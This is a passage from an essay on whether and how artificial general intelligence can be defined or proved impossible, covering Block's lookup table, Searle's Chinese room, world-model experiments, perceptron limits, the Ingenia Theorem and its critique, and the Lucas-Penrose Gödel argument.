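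Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a further step that several critics have taken. They argue that if a program is small enough to exist and still converses well, we can explain its success only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts, learns and reasons. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. It would mean that when a compact program and an enormous one give exactly the same replies, only the compact one has a mind, because of its size. His caution seems right, because a compact program must exploit patterns, but doing so need not amount to reasoning. Programs that compress text files also exploit patterns, for example, and nobody thinks they understand the files.

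Block had foreseen an amendment like this, which would require a machine to give sensible replies without an explosion in the resources it uses. He answered that anyone who adds this requirement has conceded his main point, because it is a condition on how the machine works. Shieber accepts that the lookup-table machine is conceivable, and that passing a test therefore can't logically guarantee intelligence. He argues only that a short test, with some very weak assumptions about physics, can rule this machine out in practice. He leaves open whether some other argument shows that a machine could pass and still not be intelligent.

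Block's argument therefore still works against defining intelligence as behaviour, but it gives little reason to think a real machine works purely by memorisation. A mixture is more plausible, and Block himself suggested one that stores a modest number of conversations and fills the gaps with tricks like ELIZA's. It would only have to do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things.

### The Chinese room

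Searle (1980) made a more sweeping claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant after his hamburger arrived burnt, the program could infer that he hadn't eaten it. Some researchers said such a program literally understood the story.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back when he receives certain others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the symbols he receives include stories and questions, and the ones he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that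 he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Block excludes one kind of processing, while Searle argues that no program is enough for understanding. If Searle is right, a complete description of a machine's program could never show that the machine understands.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, Searle thought the system couldn't either.

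This conclusion doesn't follow as easily as it seems to. A laptop can imitate an old games console, and the imitated console runs games that the laptop's own operating system can't open. John McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) makes a similar point by calling the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thinks Jekyll does if certain other conditions for understanding are met. The reply shows that Searle hasn't ruled out understanding in the system, but to conclude that the system does understand, we would still need to show that it meets those conditions.

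Another reply puts the room inside a robot, so that some of the symbols come from a camera and others move the robot's limbs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle answered that he would still only be following rules, and that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. Harnad would agree that it takes more, since he thought words get their meaning partly through contact with things.

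Searle thinks understanding depends on causal powers of the brain, which another machine might have but could not get just by running a program. He doesn't say which powers these are. His argument bears less directly on AGI than people often assume, because it concerns understanding and begins with a program whose answers are already perfect. If AGI means broad competence, a machine could have it without understanding anything, as in the Chinese room.

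### Turing's polite convention

Turing had answered an earlier objection of this kind. In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who later joined him on the radio, said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Instead of arguing about this, he wrote, people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most people to drop the objection rather than doubt that others have minds.

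Searle answered that he was asking what we are saying about other people when we say they understand things, not how we know that they do. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who has to judge a particular machine.

Turing's reply works well against a demand for certainty, but it is weaker against someone who would accept ordinary evidence as long as it included more than behaviour. We know that other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, so their conversation isn't our only reason to think they have minds. If a surgeon opened a friend's head and found a tape of stored conversations, many of us would at least wonder whether the convention still applied.

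Block considered what he would say if all human brains turned out to work like his machine. He wasn't sure, but he thought "intelligence" might refer to whatever goes on in people, in which case his machine would be intelligent. He thought psychology had given us overwhelming evidence that people don't work like the machine.

### Candidates for the missing ingredient

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system stores symbols as physical patterns, combines them into expressions, and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy these expressions. Ordinary computers meet this definition. Newell and Simon thought that a large enough one could be organised to act intelligently, not that every computer was intelligent, so their proposal doesn't distinguish intelligent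 symbol systems from other symbol systems.

Whether symbols are necessary depends on what counts as a symbol. In a neural network, a pattern across thousands of numbers might stand for "coffee", though no single number does. If such patterns count as symbols, Newell and Simon's claim is easy to defend but rules out very little. If they don't, the success of language models is evidence against the claim.

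Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system must have limited memory and processing power, respond in real time and accept tasks that nobody anticipated. The definition excludes the lookup-table machine, whose makers anticipated everything, and AIXI, which needs unlimited computation. Any real machine in an unfamiliar kitchen faces these limits, so the condition seems necessary for general intelligence in practice.

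It is less clear that adaptation is sufficient for general intelligence. An insect adapts with very limited knowledge and resources, so we would still need to say how much adaptation makes a system general. A language model can adjust to new information within a conversation but may retain none of it afterwards, and it is unclear from Wang's short formula whether that is enough.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, give a more detailed specification with five features: senses that work together in a body, built-in directives, knowledge structures that the system keeps revising, many connected specialist parts, and a layer that coordinates them. They add a sixth, interconnectedness, but admit they have no independent way to measure it. They also leave open whether a system with all five measurable features would be truly intelligent.

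Their best argument for looking inside is that a test score depends on both a model's ability and the material it has seen, so a model that fails may be unable to reason or may just never have met the material. But they also distinguish human-like intelligence, which works the way ours does, from human-level intelligence, which performs as well as ours. A system can have either without the other. The features they propose describe human-like intelligence, so a machine might lack several of them and still match people across a wide range of work.

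Another candidate is a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. A robot that finds every cup dirty needs some idea of what will happen if it washes one. In a simplified mathematical setting, Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals, each requiring several steps, must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This is a strong argument that general agents need world models. But the proof recovers the model from the agent's choices, so a large enough lookup table that produced the same choices would have one too. To exclude the table, we would have to require that the system store the model compactly and use it to work out what to do.

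The word "understanding" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean being able to explain a concept, recognise examples of it, apply it to new cases and notice mistakes. A general intelligence would certainly need these abilities, but we can test for them by behaviour. Searle meant something beyond these abilities, and nobody has shown that a machine without it would be worse at any task.

Consciousness is harder still, because there is no agreed test for it. People solve some problems without being aware of how they do it, so competence doesn't always seem to require conscious thought, though it sometimes might. Subasioglu and Subasioglu deliberately avoid making their definition depend on consciousness, and Gubrud, who coined the term AGI, didn't require it either. Someone who does require it is probably asking whether a machine has experiences, which matters a great deal morally but is a different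 question from how much the machine can do.

### Why a specification is hard to write

Block asks us to imagine meeting Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were never intelligent. A definition of intelligence that stays close to the human brain would lead to that conclusion.

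A looser definition has the opposite problem. It attributes mental properties to things that don't have them, which Block calls liberalism in *Troubles with Functionalism*. "Stores and manipulates symbols" applies to a payroll program, and "adapts to its environment" applies to a thermostat that learns when its owner gets up. Block avoids both problems by saying only what intelligence is not. He rules out the lookup table because its processing lacks the necessary "richness", and says he wishes he could explain what that richness is. His argument doesn't need that explanation, but a definition of AGI does.

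We can describe one mechanism at several levels, which makes it harder to define general intelligence by what goes on inside. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from the procedure it uses and from the physical parts that carry it out. A pocket calculator computes sums, may do so by adding digits and carrying, and runs on transistors that switch on and off. All three descriptions can be true at once. Similarly, a language model may be working out who committed the murder in a detective story even though it is also multiplying large tables of numbers and predicting the next piece of text.

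A definition has to specify the level at which a machine must resemble us. If the resemblance must be physical, perhaps only brains qualify. If the machine only has to compute what we compute, the definition again depends on behaviour, and the lookup-table machine qualifies. Requiring a similar procedure seems most promising, but then we need to know how similar it must be. Block illustrated the difficulty with machines that simulate a person's particles, neurons or psychology. He thought the particle simulator was not intelligent, and doubted that even simulating a person's thinking was thinking. Shieber reports that Block later told him this last suggestion went too far.

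A mature theory of intelligence might settle the question, as chemistry settled what water is. Hall admits that nobody knows which pieces of intelligence are essential, and that still seems right. Wang notes that copying the brain's structure may reproduce biological details that don't matter, while looking for a single principle may fail because intelligence has too many aspects for one theory to explain. He adds that the best way to achieve one of these goals is usually a poor way to achieve the others.

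### What researchers have found inside models

Researchers can still test narrower claims about what a system contains. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves, although nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. This is good evidence that it used a model of the board and hadn't just memorised sequences. But the network could only play Othello, so having a world model doesn't make a system general.

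Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that a network can make good predictions even if its model of the world is wrong. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always gave legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist and could not exist. A driver with an accurate map would take another route if a street were closed, but closing about 1% of the streets reduced one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

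A later study by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), looked at inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to prefer some patterns over others. The researchers trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, to see whether it would use Newton's law of gravitation. Its answers fitted formulas that made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems.

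These experiments show that accurate prediction is weak evidence of a correct underlying model. They don't show that large language models lack world models, since the networks were small and had learned from one kind of data. They also don't show that a system without the right model is unintelligent, since Kepler predicted the planets' positions well without knowing the law of gravitation.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use the concepts they could define. They asked models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise examples, produce new ones and edit passages to fit. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often failed to use them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that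 didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

A person who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually follow it, which is why a few questions are enough to test a student. The study shows that this shortcut can fail with language models. Its evidence is still behavioural, because the researchers compared answers and did not examine what happened inside the models. The results show that these models had an uneven grasp of certain concepts in 2025, but not that they understood nothing. Newer models may do better.

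In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in a language model. The psychologist Bernard Baars had proposed that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, in what he called a global workspace. A structure that did this in a machine could help it apply what it knows about one subject to another. It would not establish that the machine is conscious, because Baars's theory is disputed. Nor would it establish that the machine's intelligence is general. Baars took the idea partly from programs such as Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system of the 1970s whose parts shared their guesses on a common "blackboard". Hearsay-II could only recognise speech, with a vocabulary of about a thousand words.

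## Why vague requirements resist impossibility proofs

Nobody has managed to specify what must go on inside a machine for it to be generally intelligent. This is a problem both for people trying to build AGI and for anyone trying to prove that it can't exist. Such a proof would be a negative result, which shows that no machine of a given kind can have a given property, or that finding one that does would take an infeasible amount of effort. A negative result has to define the kind of machine and the property precisely, and its argument has to cover every machine of that kind. Mathematicians have proved many negative results about computers, and a few people believe they have proved one about AGI.

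### What a perceptron cannot do

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a model example in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network. The simplest version takes inputs that are each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights.

Suppose we want a perceptron with two inputs to answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. Four things must then be true:

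- With both inputs at 0, the answer is no, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first at 1, the answer is yes, so a > t.
- With only the second at 1, the answer is yes, so b > t.
- With both at 1, the answer is no, so a + b ≤ t.

The second and third conditions give a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. Suitable weights therefore don't exist, so no amount of training can find them.

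Minsky and Papert proved similar results for larger perceptrons, which combine the outputs of many small detectors, each covering part of a picture. Such a perceptron can tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots, for example, only if at least one detector covers the whole picture. The algebra applies to every possible choice of weights, so they didn't need to test perceptrons one at a time.

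Adding a second layer to the two-input perceptron removes the single-layer limit, because one unit can detect "at least one input is 1", another can detect "both are 1", and a third can subtract the second from the first. Minsky and Papert suspected that networks with more layers would also be a dead end, but they did not prove it. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Michael Guerzhoy (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, distinguishes the proven limit on what single-layer perceptrons can represent from the broader claim that even layered networks could not handle complex functions at the scales then available. The theorem still holds, but the broader claim has become hard to defend, since today's language models are networks with many layers.

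### Strawberries and cream

In his 1950 paper, Turing addressed a much looser kind of impossibility claim, that no machine would ever do X. His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He noted that people seldom gave reasons for these claims. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useful only for narrow purposes, and he compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

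Some claims about what machines can't do become false as soon as we make them precise. For example, a machine that draws general conclusions from limited evidence will sometimes be wrong, so machines can make mistakes. Other claims are hard to make precise. Turing said that someone might be able to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but that trying would be idiotic. If enjoying strawberries means choosing them over turnips and describing the taste convincingly, a machine could probably do it, but if it means having a pleasant experience, nobody knows how to check.

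Vagueness can also make critics' claims hard to refute. In 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in The New York Times that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking, and that ChatGPT is not. Guerzhoy points out that this could mean either that a language model can't produce the kind of answers moral thinking produces, or that whatever it produces is not moral thinking. If a model wrote a careful moral judgement, that would be evidence against the first claim, but a critic could always say he had meant the second.

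In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a claim that was easier to test than most of those on Turing's list. They gave the language model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", saw it fail, and argued that the task was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3 appeared in the same year and could do simple sums, which showed that they were wrong.

### Eight tasks out of ten, again

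A sharpening is one way of making a vague requirement precise. Suppose an AGI must be able to do "most" of ten tasks. Sharpenings of this requirement include "at least six", "at least seven" and "at least eight", which is the threshold in the bet between Marcus and Brundage.

A machine that must do at least eight of ten tasks can pass by doing every task in any one of 45 different sets of eight. If a mathematician proves that no machine can do one of the ten tasks, 9 of those sets remain. A proof for a second task leaves only 1 set, and a proof for a third leaves none. If the requirement had been all ten tasks, the first proof would have been enough to show that no machine could pass.

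The table gives the number of sets left under different sharpenings.

| Tasks proved impossible | All ten | At least eight | At least seven | At least six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45 | 120 | 210 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 36 | 84 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ruling out the claim that a machine could do at least m of n tasks takes n − m + 1 proofs, each showing that one task is impossible. A critic who has proved three tasks impossible has therefore refuted the claim that a machine could do eight of the ten. But if the optimist only said "most", they can fall back to seven. That would be cheating if they had agreed to eight beforehand. Otherwise, the critic needs two more proofs to refute "most".

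So far each proof has ruled out a single task. Two tasks can also be jointly impossible, meaning that a machine could do either one but no machine could do both. If two of the ten tasks conflict like this, 28 of the 45 sets of eight contain both and are ruled out, which leaves 17. Three conflicting pairs with no tasks in common would rule out all 45, although each of the ten tasks is possible by itself. A machine that does eight tasks skips only two, so it would have to do both tasks in at least one of the pairs. A critic can therefore also try to prove that tasks conflict. Even if ten machines each do a different one of the tasks, we can't conclude that one machine could do all ten.

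Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it always does at least as well as a person. The idea behind the proof goes back to Turing's work on whether programs eventually stop. Roughly, suppose a program asks the system whether the program itself will ever stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever. If the system answers no, or gives no answer within a minute, the program stops. Either answer would be false, so an accurate system must give no answer. A person who trusts the system can work this out and correctly predict that the program will stop.

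This is a real theorem, but it depends on strict definitions. A system that makes one false claim in a million answers is not accurate under those definitions, yet it could still be more reliable than any human expert. Similarly, the proof that nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence is sound, but few people would say a machine must be a perfect agent to count as an AGI.

The individual tasks also need more precise definitions. If each of the ten had three reasonable readings, the list would have 3^10, or 59,049, readings even before deciding how many tasks a machine must do. One proof may cover thousands of them. For instance, if the readings of a task run from easy to hard, proving the easiest one impossible shows that the others are impossible too. But readings often differ in kind. A "Pulitzer-calibre" book could be one that wins the prize, one that critics can't tell from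 a winner, or one that people still read in fifty years, and it isn't obvious which of these is easiest.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) attempts to prove a negative result about AGI. It accepts that human thinking is, or can be understood as, a form of computation, and therefore that a computer could think like a human in principle. But it argues that nobody could produce such a computer by machine learning in practice, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

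They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Real engineers must use messy text from the internet, but Dr. Ingenia can draw as many perfect examples as she likes. She can also freely use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They reason that if her problem is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for OpenAI.

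Van Rooij and colleagues call her problem AI-by-Learning and state it formally. They write situations and behaviours as strings of 0s and 1s. D is the distribution that the examples come from, n is the maximum length of a situation, and K is the amount of memory available for the finished program. Dr. Ingenia has to find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

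Here s is a situation drawn at random from D, and B_s is the set of things a person might do in that situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, so |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random from B is human-like. The left side is the probability that A's behaviour is human-like.

ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat chance. It can be tiny, as long as it is "non-negligible", meaning that for large n it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might do ten of them, chance is 1%. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², A would need to be right 1.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method only needs a non-negligible probability, δ(n), of finding such an algorithm.

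### From Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning

Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to it would also solve another problem they already know to be hard. The usual standard of hardness is NP-hardness. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes how, in the 1970s, NP-hardness became a sufficient reason to regard a problem as intractable, as researchers found it in more and more problems that they already believed to be hard.

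Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone draws strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, from some distribution. They promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program, no longer than k, predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Its accuracy is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

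For n = 10,000 and c = 0.5, the extra term in the second case is less than 10^−30. The two cases could hardly be more different, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. So a program that predicts every label might exist but be very hard to find.

The reduction then works as follows:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and let her method learn from them, with K equal to k.
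3. Test the resulting algorithm on fresh examples. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best algorithm.
4. If the best one clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.
5. This procedure is fast and nearly always right, so it solves Perfect-vs-Chance.
6. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

They call this the Ingenia Theorem and conclude from it that any AI engineers build in the next few decades or so will be a "decoy", which may look human-like but is wrong in exponentially many situations. In their view, if an AI seems very human-like to you, you haven't tested it critically enough. They apply these conclusions to single capacities such as language and reasoning as well as to whole minds. They also rule out building a mind in pieces, since a tractable way to make and combine the pieces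 would be a tractable way to make the whole.

They also argue for a more modest conclusion, that AGI is not inevitable. To know that a search will succeed, they say, you need a practical procedure that provably finds what you're looking for, and nobody has one for AGI. They are right about that, so "inevitable" was always too strong a word. But people often have good reason to expect a search to succeed even when they can't prove it will, so this argument is much weaker against the claim that AGI is merely likely.

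### One letter, two distributions

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof addresses the wrong problem. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour in human situations, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The reduction needs this freedom because the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance needn't have anything to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on them, in which case step 5 doesn't follow.

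We could avoid the gap by requiring Dr. Ingenia's method to work for every distribution. The proof would then be valid, but the name AI-by-Learning would be misleading, because the problem would be to learn any efficiently computable pattern from examples. Researchers have known since the 1980s that, under the usual assumptions, no practical method can do that.

Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof does not depend on the behaviours being human, so we can replace them with labels such as "goldfish" or "teapot". The same steps would then prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet's photographs, which neural networks have been doing successfully since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Guerzhoy adds this task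 because it is too easy for anyone to defend the proof by saying that the networks got lucky with an intractable problem.

This criticism seems logically decisive to me, or at least I can't see how the published argument survives it. The difference between one distribution and all distributions is central to the criticism.

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some algorithm produces human behaviour. A "learning method" that ignored its examples and printed that algorithm would solve Dr. Ingenia's problem at once, although it would fail on nearly every other distribution. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but a theorem about all distributions can't rule it out, or rule out more plausible methods that start with much of what they need.

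The theorem's low standard is also a problem. If behaviours are typed replies of 500 characters, almost every possible string is gibberish, so the chance of producing a human-like reply at random is practically zero. A language model that replied sensibly one time in a hundred would beat chance by nearly one percentage point. Today's models do far better than that, yet van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing systems fail to meet the standard. They could correctly answer that the margin must hold as situations get longer and longer, but then the theorem implies little about situations of any particular length.

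Guerzhoy compares the error to a common misunderstanding of worst cases. In SAT, a computer has to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. SAT is NP-hard, but there is a fast method if each condition mentions at most two statements. Proving that SAT is hard in general therefore doesn't show that a particular case is hard. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues more broadly that results in complexity theory mostly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit, so they have little practical bearing on what AI or people can do. This is slightly overstated, since cryptography relies on problems that are hard in practice. But *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, while our codes remain unbroken.

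### Three barriers to a repair

Guerzhoy thinks it makes sense to try a reduction similar to the proof's for real human behaviour, but it could succeed only if learning that behaviour is NP-hard, which nobody has shown. He describes three barriers to such an attempt.

The first is that they would have to define human behaviour mathematically, because a proof about D needs a definition of D, and "whatever people do" isn't one. Showing that human behaviour is almost arbitrary might be enough, but human behaviour appears to be highly structured. For example, people who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who write mostly produce grammatical sentences. The known unlearnable distributions look quite different. Some come from cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output.

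The second barrier is that anyone who looks instead for an unlearnable part of human behaviour must show that failing to learn it matters. People can follow algorithms, so some of what they do may be as hard to learn as the hardest algorithms. But working memory is small, and people use pen and paper for anything complicated. Learning may become much easier if the examples include what they write down, while leaving it out may make the problem unlearnable for an uninteresting reason. For instance, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but this is not a defect in the learner. It is also unclear whether people can carry out every algorithm or only those they have been taught and close relatives of them, many of which a model may have seen as computer code.

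### Mushrooms and free lunches

The third barrier is inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems explain why every learner has to prefer some patterns over others.

Suppose mushrooms differ in only three ways: they are red or not, spotted or not, and ringed or not. That makes eight kinds, and 2^8 = 256 possible rules about which kinds are poisonous. You have tested seven kinds and want to know about the eighth. Two of the 256 rules fit your results, one in which the eighth kind is poisonous and one in which it is safe. If all the rules are equally likely, you can learn nothing about the eighth kind from your seven tests. A careful scientist would do no better than someone who always guessed the opposite.

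Now suppose poison depends on a single feature, so that, for example, all the red ones are poisonous, or all the unspotted ones. That leaves six possible rules, and a learner that assumes only one feature matters can find the right one with at most three well-chosen tests. This assumption is the learner's inductive bias. If poison actually depended on a combination of features, the same bias would lead the learner to a wrong rule, which could be fatal.

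The no-free-lunch theorems generalise the first case. No learner beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible pattern. The theorems don't show that learning is impossible in a world where some patterns are much more common than others, as seems to be true of ours. In image recognition, for example, a convolutional neural network looks for the same small features everywhere in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an ear looks like in each corner. Guerzhoy attributes the early success on ImageNet to biases of this kind.

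A proof that machines can't learn human behaviour would therefore have to show that no bias is suited to learning it, or that nobody could find such a bias. The Ingenia Theorem shows neither, though Guerzhoy accepts that we may never discover good biases for training an AGI. The network that predicted planetary orbits without learning Newton's law shows that a learner can do very well on its training task and still have the wrong bias for the next one.

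### The restatement of 2026

Guerzhoy's criticism has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. It seems to have received no direct reply. In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated the conclusion more strongly in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, writing that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. A preprint of their article presents the earlier theorem as established and does not cite Guerzhoy.

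Even a sound version of the theorem would not support the claim about the sun. NP-hardness describes how the difficulty of a problem grows in the worst case. To estimate a number of years, we would also need to know how large the relevant problem is and how fast the best method runs at that size.

Much of the article doesn't depend on the theorem, however. Van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists not to use AI systems in place of human participants and not to mistake prediction for explanation, which is good advice even if AGI arrives next year. People could predict the tides from tables, for example, long before they could explain them by the moon's gravity.

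### Gödel's theorem and a premise about people

An older argument also joins a sound theorem to a claim that the theorem doesn't cover. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with mechanical rules and enough arithmetic cannot prove some truths of arithmetic. For each such system he constructed a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved that sentence, it would have proved something false. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

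The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this against mechanical theories of the mind in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books from 1989 onwards. It runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose a computer could do everything that a mathematician's mind does.
2. The computer's proofs would follow some formal system, which has a Gödel sentence that the computer can't prove.
3. The mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
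4. So the mathematician can do something that the computer can't, which contradicts the first step.

The argument still has supporters. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) lists it among several serious challenges to the view that the mind is a computer.

Gödel's theorem supports the second step but not the third, which is a premise about people. The mathematician can prove that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but a computer can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, she would have to know that the system describing her own mind is consistent. Such a system would be enormously complicated, and most people hold some beliefs that contradict each other. In 1950, Turing accepted that every particular machine has limits of this kind, but noted that people had only stated, without proof, that the human intellect has none.

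The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and assert it, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. This doesn't show that his mind is a different kind from theirs.

Even if the argument worked, it would show only that computers lack one mathematical ability that very few educated adults ever use. Under an "eight of ten" rule, a computer would fail at most one task because of it. The argument would also apply only to ordinary computers. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thinking may be a computational process in some sense, though not one that a standard computer could carry out. An artificial system built on other principles might still be able to carry it out.

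### What follows when a proof fails

The vagueness that keeps these arguments from ruling out AGI also keeps anyone from proving that it is possible. Suppose engineers built a machine that did seven of our ten tasks, and mathematicians then proved the other three impossible for any machine. Everyone would know which of the tasks machines can do, but people could still disagree about whether AGI had arrived or was impossible, depending on whether they took "most" to mean seven tasks or eight.

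Guerzhoy suspects that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, it will happen before anyone formally proves that the system is human-level, let alone that such a system was possible. He also thinks formalising an argument is worthwhile even when the proof fails. The Ingenia Theorem supports this view, because van Rooij and colleagues wrote down their assumptions and he could find the one that didn't hold. He warns that "too much nuance can make a theory be too flexible to refute", and this applies equally to predictions that AGI will come and that it never will.

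The failure of the Ingenia Theorem, however, is not good evidence that AGI is feasible. A failed impossibility proof supports feasibility only to the extent that we would expect the failure more if AGI were feasible than if it weren't. Since nobody can define human behaviour mathematically, we would expect proofs like this one to fail in either case.

Human beings might seem to be better evidence, because natural processes have produced general intelligence at least once. Guerzhoy uses this against arguments from complexity. He reasons that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt P ≠ NP than believe in that much luck. A simpler explanation is that producing such creatures was never intractable.

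*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, suggests that designing an AGI from scratch may be intractable, since evolution may have produced intelligence by luck. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, so our existence would look the same to us whether such planets were common or extremely rare. This selection effect weakens our existence as evidence that intelligence is easy to produce, but it gives no positive reason to think that producing it is so hard. For that, the post relies on a hypothesis about how complex an AGI program would have to be. Engineers also don't have to start from scratch as evolution did, since they can study brains and train their systems on an enormous record of what people have written and done.

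## Whether existing systems already qualify

A working AGI would show that AGI is possible better than any proof could, and some people think we already have one. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science, argued this in a comment in Nature. They wrote that the evidence that AI already has human-level intelligence is clear.

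### The argument in Nature

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, quotes their explanation before criticizing it. The system needs both breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they consider any exact threshold arbitrary and rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

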